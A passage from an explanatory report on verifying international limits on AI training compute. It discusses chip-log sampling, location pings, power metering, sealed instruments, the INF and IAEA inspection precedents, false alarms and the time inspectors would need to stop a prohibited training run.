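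The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, including the training data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints, and would give inspectors hashes of these records. Inspectors would later select chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read the hashes stored on it and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and identify the run they came from, and failure to do so would suggest a violation.

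To test a transcript without exposing trade secrets, inspectors and the operator would use a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would repeat short segments of the training, compare the results with the operator's checkpoints, and report only whether they matched. Once inspectors accepted the transcript, they could use the same cluster to check how much computation the run had used.

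Shavit's formula gives the number of chips that inspectors need to sample in each monitoring period to find at least one with evidence of the run:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − F × S)] × (M ÷ T)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, M is the monitoring period in days and T is the length of the run in days. F is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run. It equals H ÷ (a × T × C), where H is the run's total FLOP, a is the number of FLOP each chip performs per day and C is the number of chips the owner has. S is the chance that a participating chip has logged at least one snapshot, which is 1 − e^(−f × M) if it logs f snapshots a day on average. The last factor, M ÷ T, reduces the sample because a long run spans several monitoring periods.

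The table gives the number of chips to sample per year for a 90% chance of detection. It assumes H100s running at full speed, a run spread over a year, monthly sampling and one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

| Size of run | Owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 | Owner with 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1×10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6×10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
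| 9.9×10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3×10^26 FLOP | Run too large for this owner | 60 | 6,020 |

By the same formula, the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 7,600 samples a year from an owner with 100,000 chips. The number is high because a violator could exceed the limit with only about 32 of those chips by running them for a long time.

A violator who finished a run quickly would be easier to catch. Suppose an operator with 100,000 declared H100s used 2,070 of them for a prohibited 14-day run. Snapshots taken before a run passes the threshold don't prove a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold. To catch a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would set the threshold at 5 × 10^23 FLOP and rely on snapshots from the second week. About half of the 2,070 chips, or 1% of all the chips on site, would log a snapshot that week.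 Inspectors who sampled about 220 chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of these.

Inspectors could check a chip's log of hashes months after a run, because each hash takes up only a few dozen bytes and the chip can keep it. Four rounds of inspection a year would mean checking 880 chips, and Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000. Without such logs, inspectors would need about 40 random visits a year to have the same chance of catching a 21-day modification.

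The operator would gain little by changing the number of chips. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors sample more times before the run ends. Using more chips for less time does not help either, because the same number of snapshots is spread across more chips. Pooling chips from several owners would work better if inspectors audited one company at a time. Shavit therefore proposes sampling the world's chips as a single stock, which would take about 232 inspectors for runs of 10^25 FLOP.

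### How much of this works today

The hardest part is checking the transcripts. Researchers have found ways to defeat earlier methods for proving that someone trained a particular model. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true history of the run and might spend more on faking a transcript than on the original training. An operator could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that they can reproduce.

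Operators could also commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they do not yet know which weights the firmware will capture. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data as it goes.

Accelerators are also used for work other than training, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish the two. Until someone finds one, owners would need to be able to exempt some chips from logging, and inspectors could give no assurance about those chips.

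Two years after Shavit's proposal, Baker and colleagues found that some of the security features it needs had become common in AI chips. However, they expected that violators could get around on-chip verification until research had advanced substantially. Their list of open problems includes detecting code and data designed to deceive inspectors who repeat only part of the training, the weakness Shavit had identified. Inspectors therefore cannot yet rely on weight snapshots to detect violations by a capable state.

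### Borrowed and unregistered accelerators

Even perfect logs on declared chips would not cover undeclared ones. In the 21-day example, any logs on the 2,070 H100s would be removed along with the chips, and the logs on the site's own accelerators would show nothing unusual. Inspectors would have to look for evidence where the chips came from, which could be another declared site or an unregistered stock.

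Suppose a state has two data centers, A and B, with 4,000 registered accelerators each. It wants to train a model on 6,000 accelerators at A, so it moves 2,000 there from B. Inspectors check that every accelerator registered at a site is present, but they do not search for others. They visit A in the middle of the run and find its 4,000 registered accelerators. The state then returns the other 2,000 to B, where inspectors find a complete inventory a week after their visit to A. If they had counted B on the same day as A, they would have found it 2,000 short.

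| Source of the 2,000 extra accelerators | Sites counted a week apart | Sites counted on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from site B | Nothing missing | 2,000 missing at B |
| Unregistered stock in a warehouse | Nothing missing | Nothing missing |

Simultaneous inventories do not help with the warehouse stock because no site is missing any listed items. They also have to take place during the loan, so the state must not know the date in advance. With dozens of sites, this would require dozens of teams to arrive unannounced on the same morning.

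A cheaper option would be for every operator to list its chips' serial numbers and rack positions in a daily mailbox declaration, like those some nuclear plants make. The same chip could not then appear on two lists for one day. The state could still falsely report the borrowed chips at B, and inspectors would discover this only if they visited B that day or had another record that contradicted the list. But the state could not change its account later to fit the other evidence.

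### Location verification

A history of each chip's location could provide evidence of a modification that has since been undone. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

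*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses ping-based geolocation as a way to enforce US export controls. It compares pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation. Only pings and physical inspections met all four of its criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The researchers recommend that a trusted third party run a central ping system and that inspectors follow up on suspicious results.

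The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. That result concerns smuggled chips, which usually stay where they are taken, so it does not show that pings would be better at finding a three-week modification.

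The main limitation of location verification is its accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It could reveal a loan of accelerators between two cities but not between two buildings on one campus. For short distances, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a scheme in which neighboring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. If a state lent out 2,000 accelerators, the ones left behind would stop receiving their replies.

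The ping history would stay on the server after the accelerators were returned, so inspectors could find a loan they had missed while it was happening. A careful operator would keep the borrowed chips disconnected from the ping system, but would then have to explain why 2,000 accelerators at B had no ping records for several weeks and say whether anyone could see them there.

An operator might also have a chip in one place respond in place of a chip in another. Current systems identify each chip by a secret key stored on it, which someone with physical access might extract. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests, which is encouraging but provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a stock of 100,000.

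A ping system might need little new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide and that existing chips would need only a firmware update. But CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators would have to use a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of chips. NVIDIA gave no date for the new requirement. Voltgrid News reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 accelerators. The tool relies on signed reports from the chips, which only NVIDIA's two latest generations support, so it would not cover the H100s in the example.

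### The stock that no registry lists

Tracking new chips does not account for those already missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, and the 21-day example needs 0.3% of that number.

Much of this hardware is presumably running in data centers, and an honest first inventory would register it, but a state that planned to cheat could hold some back. Shavit acknowledges that older chips without logging features may be impossible to modify or even find, and that they limit how small a run the scheme can reliably detect. Their importance should decline as newer chips outperform them, but the draft treaty's limit is low enough for H100s to remain useful for years.

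Accelerators can also be outside any data center without being smuggled. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. A registry would have to cover warehouses too, or an operator could use stored chips between inspections and then return them to storage.

### Power and network records

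Unregistered accelerators still use electricity, so power records may reveal chips that are missing from the chip registry. At 2.7 megawatts, the 2,070 H100s would use roughly 900 megawatt-hours over 14 days of training. The electricity company's meter would record this, and months later inspectors could still compare the readings with the operator's declarations.

A training run that drew an extra 2.7 megawatts would be hard to miss at a 10-megawatt site. At a 100-megawatt site, it would add 2.7% to the load during training and only 1.3% to the monthly total. The run could go unnoticed in a monthly bill, so an agreement would need to require electricity companies to keep detailed readings. The meter would not record power from generators brought in by truck.

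The operator could also switch off 2,070 declared accelerators and leave the total load unchanged. Power readings alone would then not reveal the modification, but workload logs would show that many declared chips had stopped running while the site's power consumption stayed the same.

Baker and colleagues call this kind of comparison compute accounting. Inspectors verify the work that the operator declares, estimate from power use or other measurements how much computation the site could have done, and check that the two agree. The operator might still claim that its declared jobs ran inefficiently and used the extra power. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best achievable efficiency and power use as an unsolved problem, and at a large site even a small prediction error could hide the run.

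Network records are easier to avoid. An internet provider's logs would show a large download, but the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large come to only about 70 terabytes of text, which an operator could carry in on a few drives. Switches inside the data center can log every device connected to them, but the operator controls those logs and could connect the extra accelerators to separate switches and remove both together.

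Electricity records are more independent when the suspected violator is a company. If a government is breaking the agreement, it may also control the electricity company, so inspectors would have reason to want their own sealed meters.

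## Continuous monitoring between visits

Sealed instruments that belong to the inspectors, such as power meters, keep recording between visits, so inspectors no longer have to arrive during the 21 days when the extra H100s are in the building. But they need to know that the instruments worked the whole time, and someone has to review the data while there is still time to act.

Nuclear inspectors call their aim continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras or sensors that nothing relevant has changed since the last verification. With such a record, inspectors can rely in June on a baseline they checked in March. The chance of catching a modification is then roughly

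chance of detection = coverage × uptime × recognition

Coverage is the share of possible hiding places the instruments monitor, uptime is the share of the time they work, and recognition is the chance that a reviewer understands what the data shows. If these were 95%, 98% and 90%, inspectors would catch 84% of modifications. The number of visits and the exposure time no longer matter, so an eight-day modification would be about as easy to catch as a 21-day one.

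This formula treats outages as accidents, but an operator may be able to cause them. If the only cameras are at the gate, the operator needs two short outages, one while trucks bring the servers in and one while they take them away. To hide the servers from cameras on the racks, the operator would have to disable those cameras for most of the three weeks.

### Stored data and live data

Some instruments keep their data on site until an inspector collects it. Others send it out as they record it. The recordings may be identical, but inspectors learn of a violation at very different times:

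detection time = wait until inspectors receive the data + wait until someone reviews it

The table assumes that an instrument registers the first undeclared accelerator on the day it arrives, and that inspectors need two weeks to review the recordings they collect on a visit.

| How inspectors get the data | Average detection time | Longest detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, collected every three months | 60 days | 105 days |
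| Stored, collected every month | 29 days | 44 days |
| Sent live, reviewed once a week | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| Sent live, with automatic alarms that someone checks within a day | Less than 1 day | 1 day |

The operator chooses when to start, so the last column matters more than the average. Only live data is sure to reach a reviewer within the 19 days the operator needs to finish training. Further training of an existing model takes six days, so even weekly reviews could be too slow. An operator who knew the review day could start just after one review and finish a day before the next.

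Some operators may prefer to store monitoring data on site because no data then leaves between visits. However, inspectors would find out late about broken equipment. If a camera fails the day after a quarterly visit, they may not know for three months. With live transmission, they would notice the missing signal the same day.

### Resident inspectors under the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union went beyond cameras in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. They used portal monitoring, the permanent observation of everything that enters and leaves a site through its gates. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, 24 hours a day, for up to 13 years. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans went to Votkinsk and the Soviets to a former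 rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant, and they were interested only in what left.

American inspectors at Votkinsk had to tell two similar missiles apart. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike, and they traveled in similar canisters and railcars, but the second stage was 2.87 meters long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long in the SS-25. The treaty therefore let the inspectors weigh and measure railcars and scan the missiles inside them. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look inside its open canister.

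The scanner, an X-ray system called CargoScan, was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. When they asked to scan a railcar on March 1, Soviet officials refused because they had not accepted the operating procedures, the storage of the data tapes or the X-ray safety rules. The railcar waited in a building under American observation until March 9, when the Soviets moved it out. The Americans had its canister opened, but two more railcars left that day without a scan. After the US secretary of state protested, both governments sent experts, who agreed on changes in five days of talks. The scanner was working by the end of the month.

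A dispute of that length at a data center would outlast the 21-day modification. An agreement could require disputed deliveries to stay outside the building, under joint seal, until the two sides settled the matter. This rule would still depend on both sides wanting a settlement. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the success of such talks often depended more on politics than on technology. Complex instruments also caused delays, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), which described some American monitoring as technological "overkill". Officials thought a later treaty might need the instruments, though.

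According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), INF monitoring ended at both plants on May 31, 2001. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under a different treaty, START I, until it expired in December 2009. RIA Novosti (2009) reported that Russia did not want the next treaty to continue the arrangement, partly because Russian inspectors had not monitored similar American plants since 2001. That treaty, New START, required only notice within 48 hours of a missile or other listed item leaving a production facility, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

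The monitoring at Votkinsk lasted for more than two decades, and Russia reportedly objected to unequal treatment rather than faulty equipment. Reciprocal treatment had been a significant issue since the first weeks, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The same issue could arise under an AI agreement if one country had many more large data centers than the other and so had to accept many more inspectors.

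### How the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge in Iran

The IAEA usually monitors sites without stationing inspectors there. It seals containers and equipment, sometimes with electronic seals that record the time of each opening. Cameras cover places where people have to work, and some instruments send their data to the agency remotely.

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the IAEA used methods like these to monitor Iranian equipment for making centrifuge parts. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says this was meant to confirm that Iran used the equipment only for permitted work. Data center inspectors would have a similar task, because the same machines can do both permitted and prohibited work.

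Iran stopped carrying out the agreement in February 2021. The cameras stayed in place, but the agency had trouble reaching them. Crisis Group quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, as warning that Iran's failure to answer requests for access to the monitoring equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. In June 2022, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed for the agreement. The agency has concluded that it can never restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges. It has reinstalled cameras at several sites, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reported, but these cannot show what happened while the equipment was gone.

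The IAEA also lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium after the attacks of June 2025. It withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimates that Iran had 441 kg of its most highly enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. According to its June 2026 report, it had verified all but 8 kg of this amount. Since the attacks, it has relied largely on commercial satellite images for the sites it cannot enter. Early in 2026, these images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. It asked for access, but Iran did not grant it.

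In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged nuclear facilities. They stopped work again after new attacks in February 2026. A year after the IAEA's statement, Murphy (2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. Four Western governments complained that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

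The IAEA has even less information about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Continuity of knowledge requires a verified baseline, which inspectors never established for this plant.

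If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh and measure its uranium again, though they might struggle to explain a shortfall. They have no similar way to reconstruct how many centrifuges its workshops made while unmonitored. A break in monitoring at a data center would present both problems. Inspectors could count the accelerators and establish a new baseline within days, but if the break had lasted three weeks, nothing they found could rule out the run in the 21-day example.

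### What each instrument would detect

The four kinds of reversible modification leave different evidence, so no single instrument covers them all.

| Monitoring | Adding accelerators | Replacing them with faster ones | Rewiring | Lending between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate checks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at both gates |
| Cameras on racks | Yes, in the rooms they cover | Yes, but it may look like a repair | Only if they cover the cables | Yes, but it may look like a repair |
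| Seals on cabinets and unused bays | Yes, in sealed spaces | Yes, but repairs also break seals | Only with seals on network ports | Yes, but repairs also break seals |
| Power meters | Only if total use rises noticeably | Unreliable | Unreliable | Only if power use changes noticeably |
| Meters on network links | Not if the new chips have their own network | Unreliable | Yes, unless new cables bypass the meters | Not if the borrowed chips have their own network |

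Inspectors at the gate would record the serial number of every accelerator that entered or left. They would need to be stricter than the Soviet inspectors at Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The Soviets could watch every vehicle that left but had to measure only those large enough to hold a missile stage, whereas a server fits in a van and a person can carry an accelerator in a bag. Gate checks would not detect undeclared chips already inside when monitoring began, so inspectors would have to search the whole site first.

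Checks at the gate would miss rewiring if the operator already has spare cables and switches on site, and any it brings in look like ordinary supplies. Inspectors could put seals on unused network ports or point cameras at the cable trays. They could also meter the links between groups of chips. Where an agreement allows only slow links between groups, the much heavier traffic of a training run would stand out. The ports need seals as well because an operator could lay a new cable that bypasses the meter.

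Seals are especially useful on empty bays, because nobody has a routine reason to open them. An operator who wanted to install 260 extra servers would have to break those seals or remove declared machines from working cabinets. Cameras on the racks would show the work but might not show the chip model inside a replacement server, so inspectors would have to compare the pictures with the serial numbers recorded at the gate.

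Power meters work less well against a careful operator, who could switch off declared machines to hide the extra load. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use when the opponent is a state, but that it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

Combining gate checks with seals on network ports would probably be the cheapest way to cover all four modifications. These measures would not detect a prohibited run on declared accelerators in their usual places, so workload logs should be used for that.

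### What inspectors could use now

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that countries could start physical inspections, chip counts and camera monitoring immediately if they granted access to the sites. They expected most of the other methods in their survey to need years of research. Their main argument for optimism is that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors allowed on site can do part of the work that would otherwise require tamper-proof chips.

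Scher and Thiergart also saw promise in two methods that need more equipment. The first, limiting the connections between groups of chips, would probably require only small changes to existing technology, along with physical monitoring. The second puts a secure processor next to each accelerator, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. This processor could control which other chips the accelerator could exchange data with, so extra cables alone would not create a larger cluster. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

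A more recent design tries to avoid special chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a system that inspectors could install in existing data centers using parts already on sale. Simple devices called network taps would copy the traffic between servers. The operator would keep the copies, and the inspectors would receive only signed hashes of them. Inspectors could later pick samples at random, and the operator would have to submit the matching data to a secure, disconnected system that reported whether the work was allowed.

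The taps are useful only if every relevant cable runs through them, so much of the design concerns physical security. Inspectors would continuously monitor the perimeter, the cabling of the taps, everyone who entered the data center, and the devices those people touched. Sensors would monitor for unusual radio signals or sounds, which servers could use to send data past the taps. Inspectors would check the sensors and any seals at random times. Cankaya does not rely on seals alone, because a capable state could practice defeating them on a replica of the site.

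Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, so the 1% target would allow about $31 million. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months. That may be optimistic, since installing CargoScan took far longer at Votkinsk alone. The design is still a draft open to experts' corrections, and attackers have yet to test the whole system. Gate checks, cameras and seals are better proven, though no inspecting body has used them to enforce a limit on AI training.

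### False alarms and repairs

Suppose a site has 500 sensors that each report four times a day, the rate Goldston and colleagues suggested for enrichment plants. Together they would send 730,000 reports a year. If one report in 10,000 is a false alarm, the site would have about 73 false alarms a year, or one every five days. Visiting the site after each one would take nearly twice as many visits as the 40 random ones that would catch the 21-day modification 90% of the time without any sensors.

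The error rate is an assumption. For one false alarm a year, it would have to fall to about one in 730,000. Inspectors could instead install the sensors in pairs and respond only when both sensors in a pair raised an alarm in the same six hours. If their errors were independent, the 250 pairs would produce a joint false alarm about once in 270 years. Real errors are not fully independent, because a power cut or a bad software update can affect both sensors at once. Requiring two alarms also increases the chance of missing a real change. If each sensor independently detects 95% of real changes, both will detect the same change only about 90% of the time.

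Inspectors could also look for clusters of alarms. At four servers to a cabinet, an operator installing 260 servers in two days would have to open 65 cabinets. Isolated faults would rarely set off that many alarms in two days, so inspectors could check a single alarm by camera and save urgent visits for clusters.

Repairs would set off many more alarms than faulty sensors would. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 47 interruptions a day. If one in ten required a technician to open a cabinet, the seals would register roughly 1,700 legitimate openings a year.

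Before starting each repair, operators could record the cabinet and the serial numbers of the old and new parts. Inspectors would compare these entries with the gate records, and faulty chips would have to leave the site or go into sealed storage. An operator who wanted to disguise the installation of the 260 servers as repairs would have to report 130 repairs a day for two days, at a site that normally has about five a day. At five extra repairs a day, the installation would take 52 days, and the gate records would still show more accelerators entering than leaving. If the operator was swapping chips for faster ones, the numbers entering and leaving would match, but the serial numbers would reveal the new models.

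Some alarms would remain unexplained. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If violators can always blame a malfunction, monitoring will deter them less. But if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants engineers to learn the system's typical errors before it is used, and wants the parties to agree in advance how much more an operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation. The draft does not specify the stages.

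### Objections about secrecy

Operators would worry that a monitoring system could also be used to steal model weights, customer data or military secrets. The physical measures require little of this information. Inspectors can check serial numbers at a gate without entering the halls, just as the inspectors at Votkinsk could do their work without entering the missile plant. Cameras on racks reveal more, including the layout of the network and how the operator responds to failures, so operators might accept seals more readily than cameras.

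Network taps are harder to accept because they copy the operator's most sensitive data. Cankaya proposes that this data never leave the building, even in encrypted form, and that only hashes and agreed results be sent out. The operator would receive a copy of everything the taps sent out and could recalculate the hashes to check that they contained no hidden messages. Both sides could inspect the radio and sound sensors, which would send only an alarm. Operators could also insist that inspectors work in teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

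These safeguards make spying harder, but they leave inspectors with less evidence. Without a recording, inspectors cannot tell what caused an alarm, so they may need to enter the site when the operator is least willing to let them in.

Governments may also fear that inspection data will help an enemy choose targets. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran raised concerns with the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and stressed that nobody should disclose or misuse what the agency learns. Hashes would not address this fear, because a register of data centers has to include their locations, though for the largest sites this may add little to what foreign intelligence services already know. A record of exactly which halls held the best accelerators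 would reveal more, and a state might agree to keep it only on site, in a jointly sealed enclosure like those used for photographs of centrifuge halls.

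## Response time, staffing and proposed inspection regimes for AI

Visits, cameras and seals can reveal undeclared accelerators, but they do not stop a training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise notes that the checks it surveys detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. In the example of 2,070 H100s, training ends on day 19, so an alarm on day 3 leaves 16 days to act, while an alarm on day 18 leaves one day.

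### From an alarm to a stopped run

After an alarm, inspectors first have to confirm that it was not caused by a fault or an ordinary repair. If they are not already at the site, they need access. An authorized person must then decide that the operator has broken the agreement, and someone must switch off the chips.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for some of these steps. A state accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was not good enough, the accuser could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would make that decision, and the draft sets no deadline for it.

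Suppose inspectors take one day to confirm the alarm, the accused state uses its full five days, and the council decides in two. Access takes another day, and inspectors need one more to find the servers and get them switched off. The total is ten days. An accuser who went straight to a challenge inspection could save five days. Resident inspectors with the authority to order a shutdown might need only half a day.

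| Response | Time taken | Alarm on day 3 | Alarm on day 10 | Alarm on day 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors order a shutdown | Half a day | Run never starts | Run stops 39% of the way through | Run stops 96% of the way through |
| Immediate challenge inspection | 5 days | Run stops 21% of the way through | Run stops 71% of the way through | Hardware left two days ago |
| Explanation first, then challenge inspection | 10 days | Run stops 57% of the way through | Training ended the day before | Hardware left a week ago |

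The last row makes the inspectors' position look better than it is, because a request for an explanation also warns the operator. The operator could then save a checkpoint and clear the racks in two days, well before anyone arrived. The draft lets officials watch a suspected site and search the people and vehicles leaving it, but only in the 24 hours before access.

An alarm is useful only if it comes at least one full response time before training ends. With a five-day response, it has to come by day 14. Further training of an existing model takes six days from the first delivery, so a five-day response would work only if the alarm came on the first day, and a ten-day response would always be too late.

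Slow decisions also make random visits less effective. With about 44 visits a year to a site, inspectors have a 90% chance of arriving before training ends. If they had to wait five days for an explanation and two more for the council to decide, they would have to arrive by day 12 to stop the training before it finished, and they would need about 70 visits a year for a 90% chance of doing so. Letting inspectors order a shutdown on the spot would therefore save about 26 visits a year at each site.

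Under the draft, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what the chips at a declared facility are doing, the operator must power them off until it has that assurance. Inspectors would not have to prove that anyone was training a prohibited model. An unreported transfer of accelerators would be a violation in any case.

Shutting down a whole site before investigating an alarm is expensive if the alarm is false. A site with 100,000 H100s has about $3.1 billion of chips. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million, excluding lost business. Switching off only the 2% of servers under suspicion would cut this to about $45,000 a day, which an operator might accept several times a year.

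*How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because a single switch can cut the power to every chip in a facility. But the operator controls that switch, and foreign inspectors cannot force a government to use it. The draft also mentions mechanisms that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely, but smuggled H100s would not have them. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. This would protect operators from abuse, though each extra approval takes time.

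The draft's most serious weakness is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centers. The draft models these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but those go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against them within 12 hours. A state whose request was vetoed could still turn to its own intelligence services or to sanctions. The draft would also allow sabotage or military action against the facility as a last resort, but few governments would want to attempt either over 260 servers.

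Even a good voting rule may not be enough. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states have not used formal challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would save the two days allowed here for the council's decision, but states would tolerate it only if false alarms were rare enough.

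### The 24-day procedure in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited how long access could take, but still allowed up to 24 days from the IAEA's request. If the IAEA suspected prohibited activity at a location Iran had not declared, it first asked for an explanation. If this did not settle the matter, the agency could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, a commission of the agreement's eight participants had up to seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it.

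These periods add up to 24 days, three more than the exposure time in the H100 example. If inspectors had requested access on the day the first truck arrived, they could have entered three days after the last server left.

Defenders of the procedure argued that 24 days was short enough because uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. Critics replied that Iran could clear away weapons work that did not involve nuclear material. A temporary set of servers is more like that work than like uranium. One advantage of the procedure over the draft AI treaty was that a decision needed only five of the eight votes, so Iran could not have blocked it even with the support of Russia and China.

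The 24-day limit did not apply to Iran's declared enrichment plants, where inspectors had much faster access. An AI agreement could likewise give inspectors faster access to declared sites than to suspected hidden ones. A large hidden data center would probably still have its cooling plant and electrical equipment after three weeks, even if the accelerators had been removed. At a declared site, that equipment is supposed to be there, so finding it would not be evidence of a violation.

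### What late detection is worth

A finished model is easy to move. Trinity Large, the model whose training took slightly more computation than the draft allows, has 400 billion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them to another country in about 11 minutes, and a fast portable drive could store them in seven minutes. Inspectors who seize the servers an hour later cannot tell how many copies exist.

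Nobody can confirm that a violator has deleted its last copy of a model. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, remains a physical object in one place, so another state may be able to find it, bargain for its return or destroy it.

Scher and colleagues argue that states have to stop dangerous training before it ends. Once a dangerous model exists, an agreement would have to control the use of chips to run models as well as to train them, which would require more invasive monitoring. They are especially concerned about models that could do much of the work of AI research. Such a model could make up for the limits on hardware by finding more efficient training methods.

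Exposure can still hurt a violator after the run. Under the draft, the council could order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Rival states could also resume their own training, which might remove the advantage the violator hoped for. Losing hardware would matter because the violator needs accelerators to run its new model for many users or on long research tasks. As in the nuclear case, the prospect of these consequences may deter some governments.

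The value of late detection also depends on the size of the violation. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. A single secret run just above the limit might therefore give the violator little more than it could have downloaded. A state seeking a large advantage would probably need several such runs or a much bigger one. If it needed several, discovering the first run late would still give other states time to act before the later ones. If one run could be decisive, late detection would be of little use because other states would already have lost.

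An agreement could also aim for less than a ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them. Its purpose would be to reduce surprises, so learning about a secret run a month late would still be useful. Daley proposes that the two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow. This should speed up the decision after an alarm and make the consequences clearer to a potential violator.

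Slowing the violator down is another way to gain time. Scher and colleagues consider destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because it would also end the safe use of existing models. Under their draft, response time depends mostly on how quickly inspectors and governments act.

### What published proposals specify

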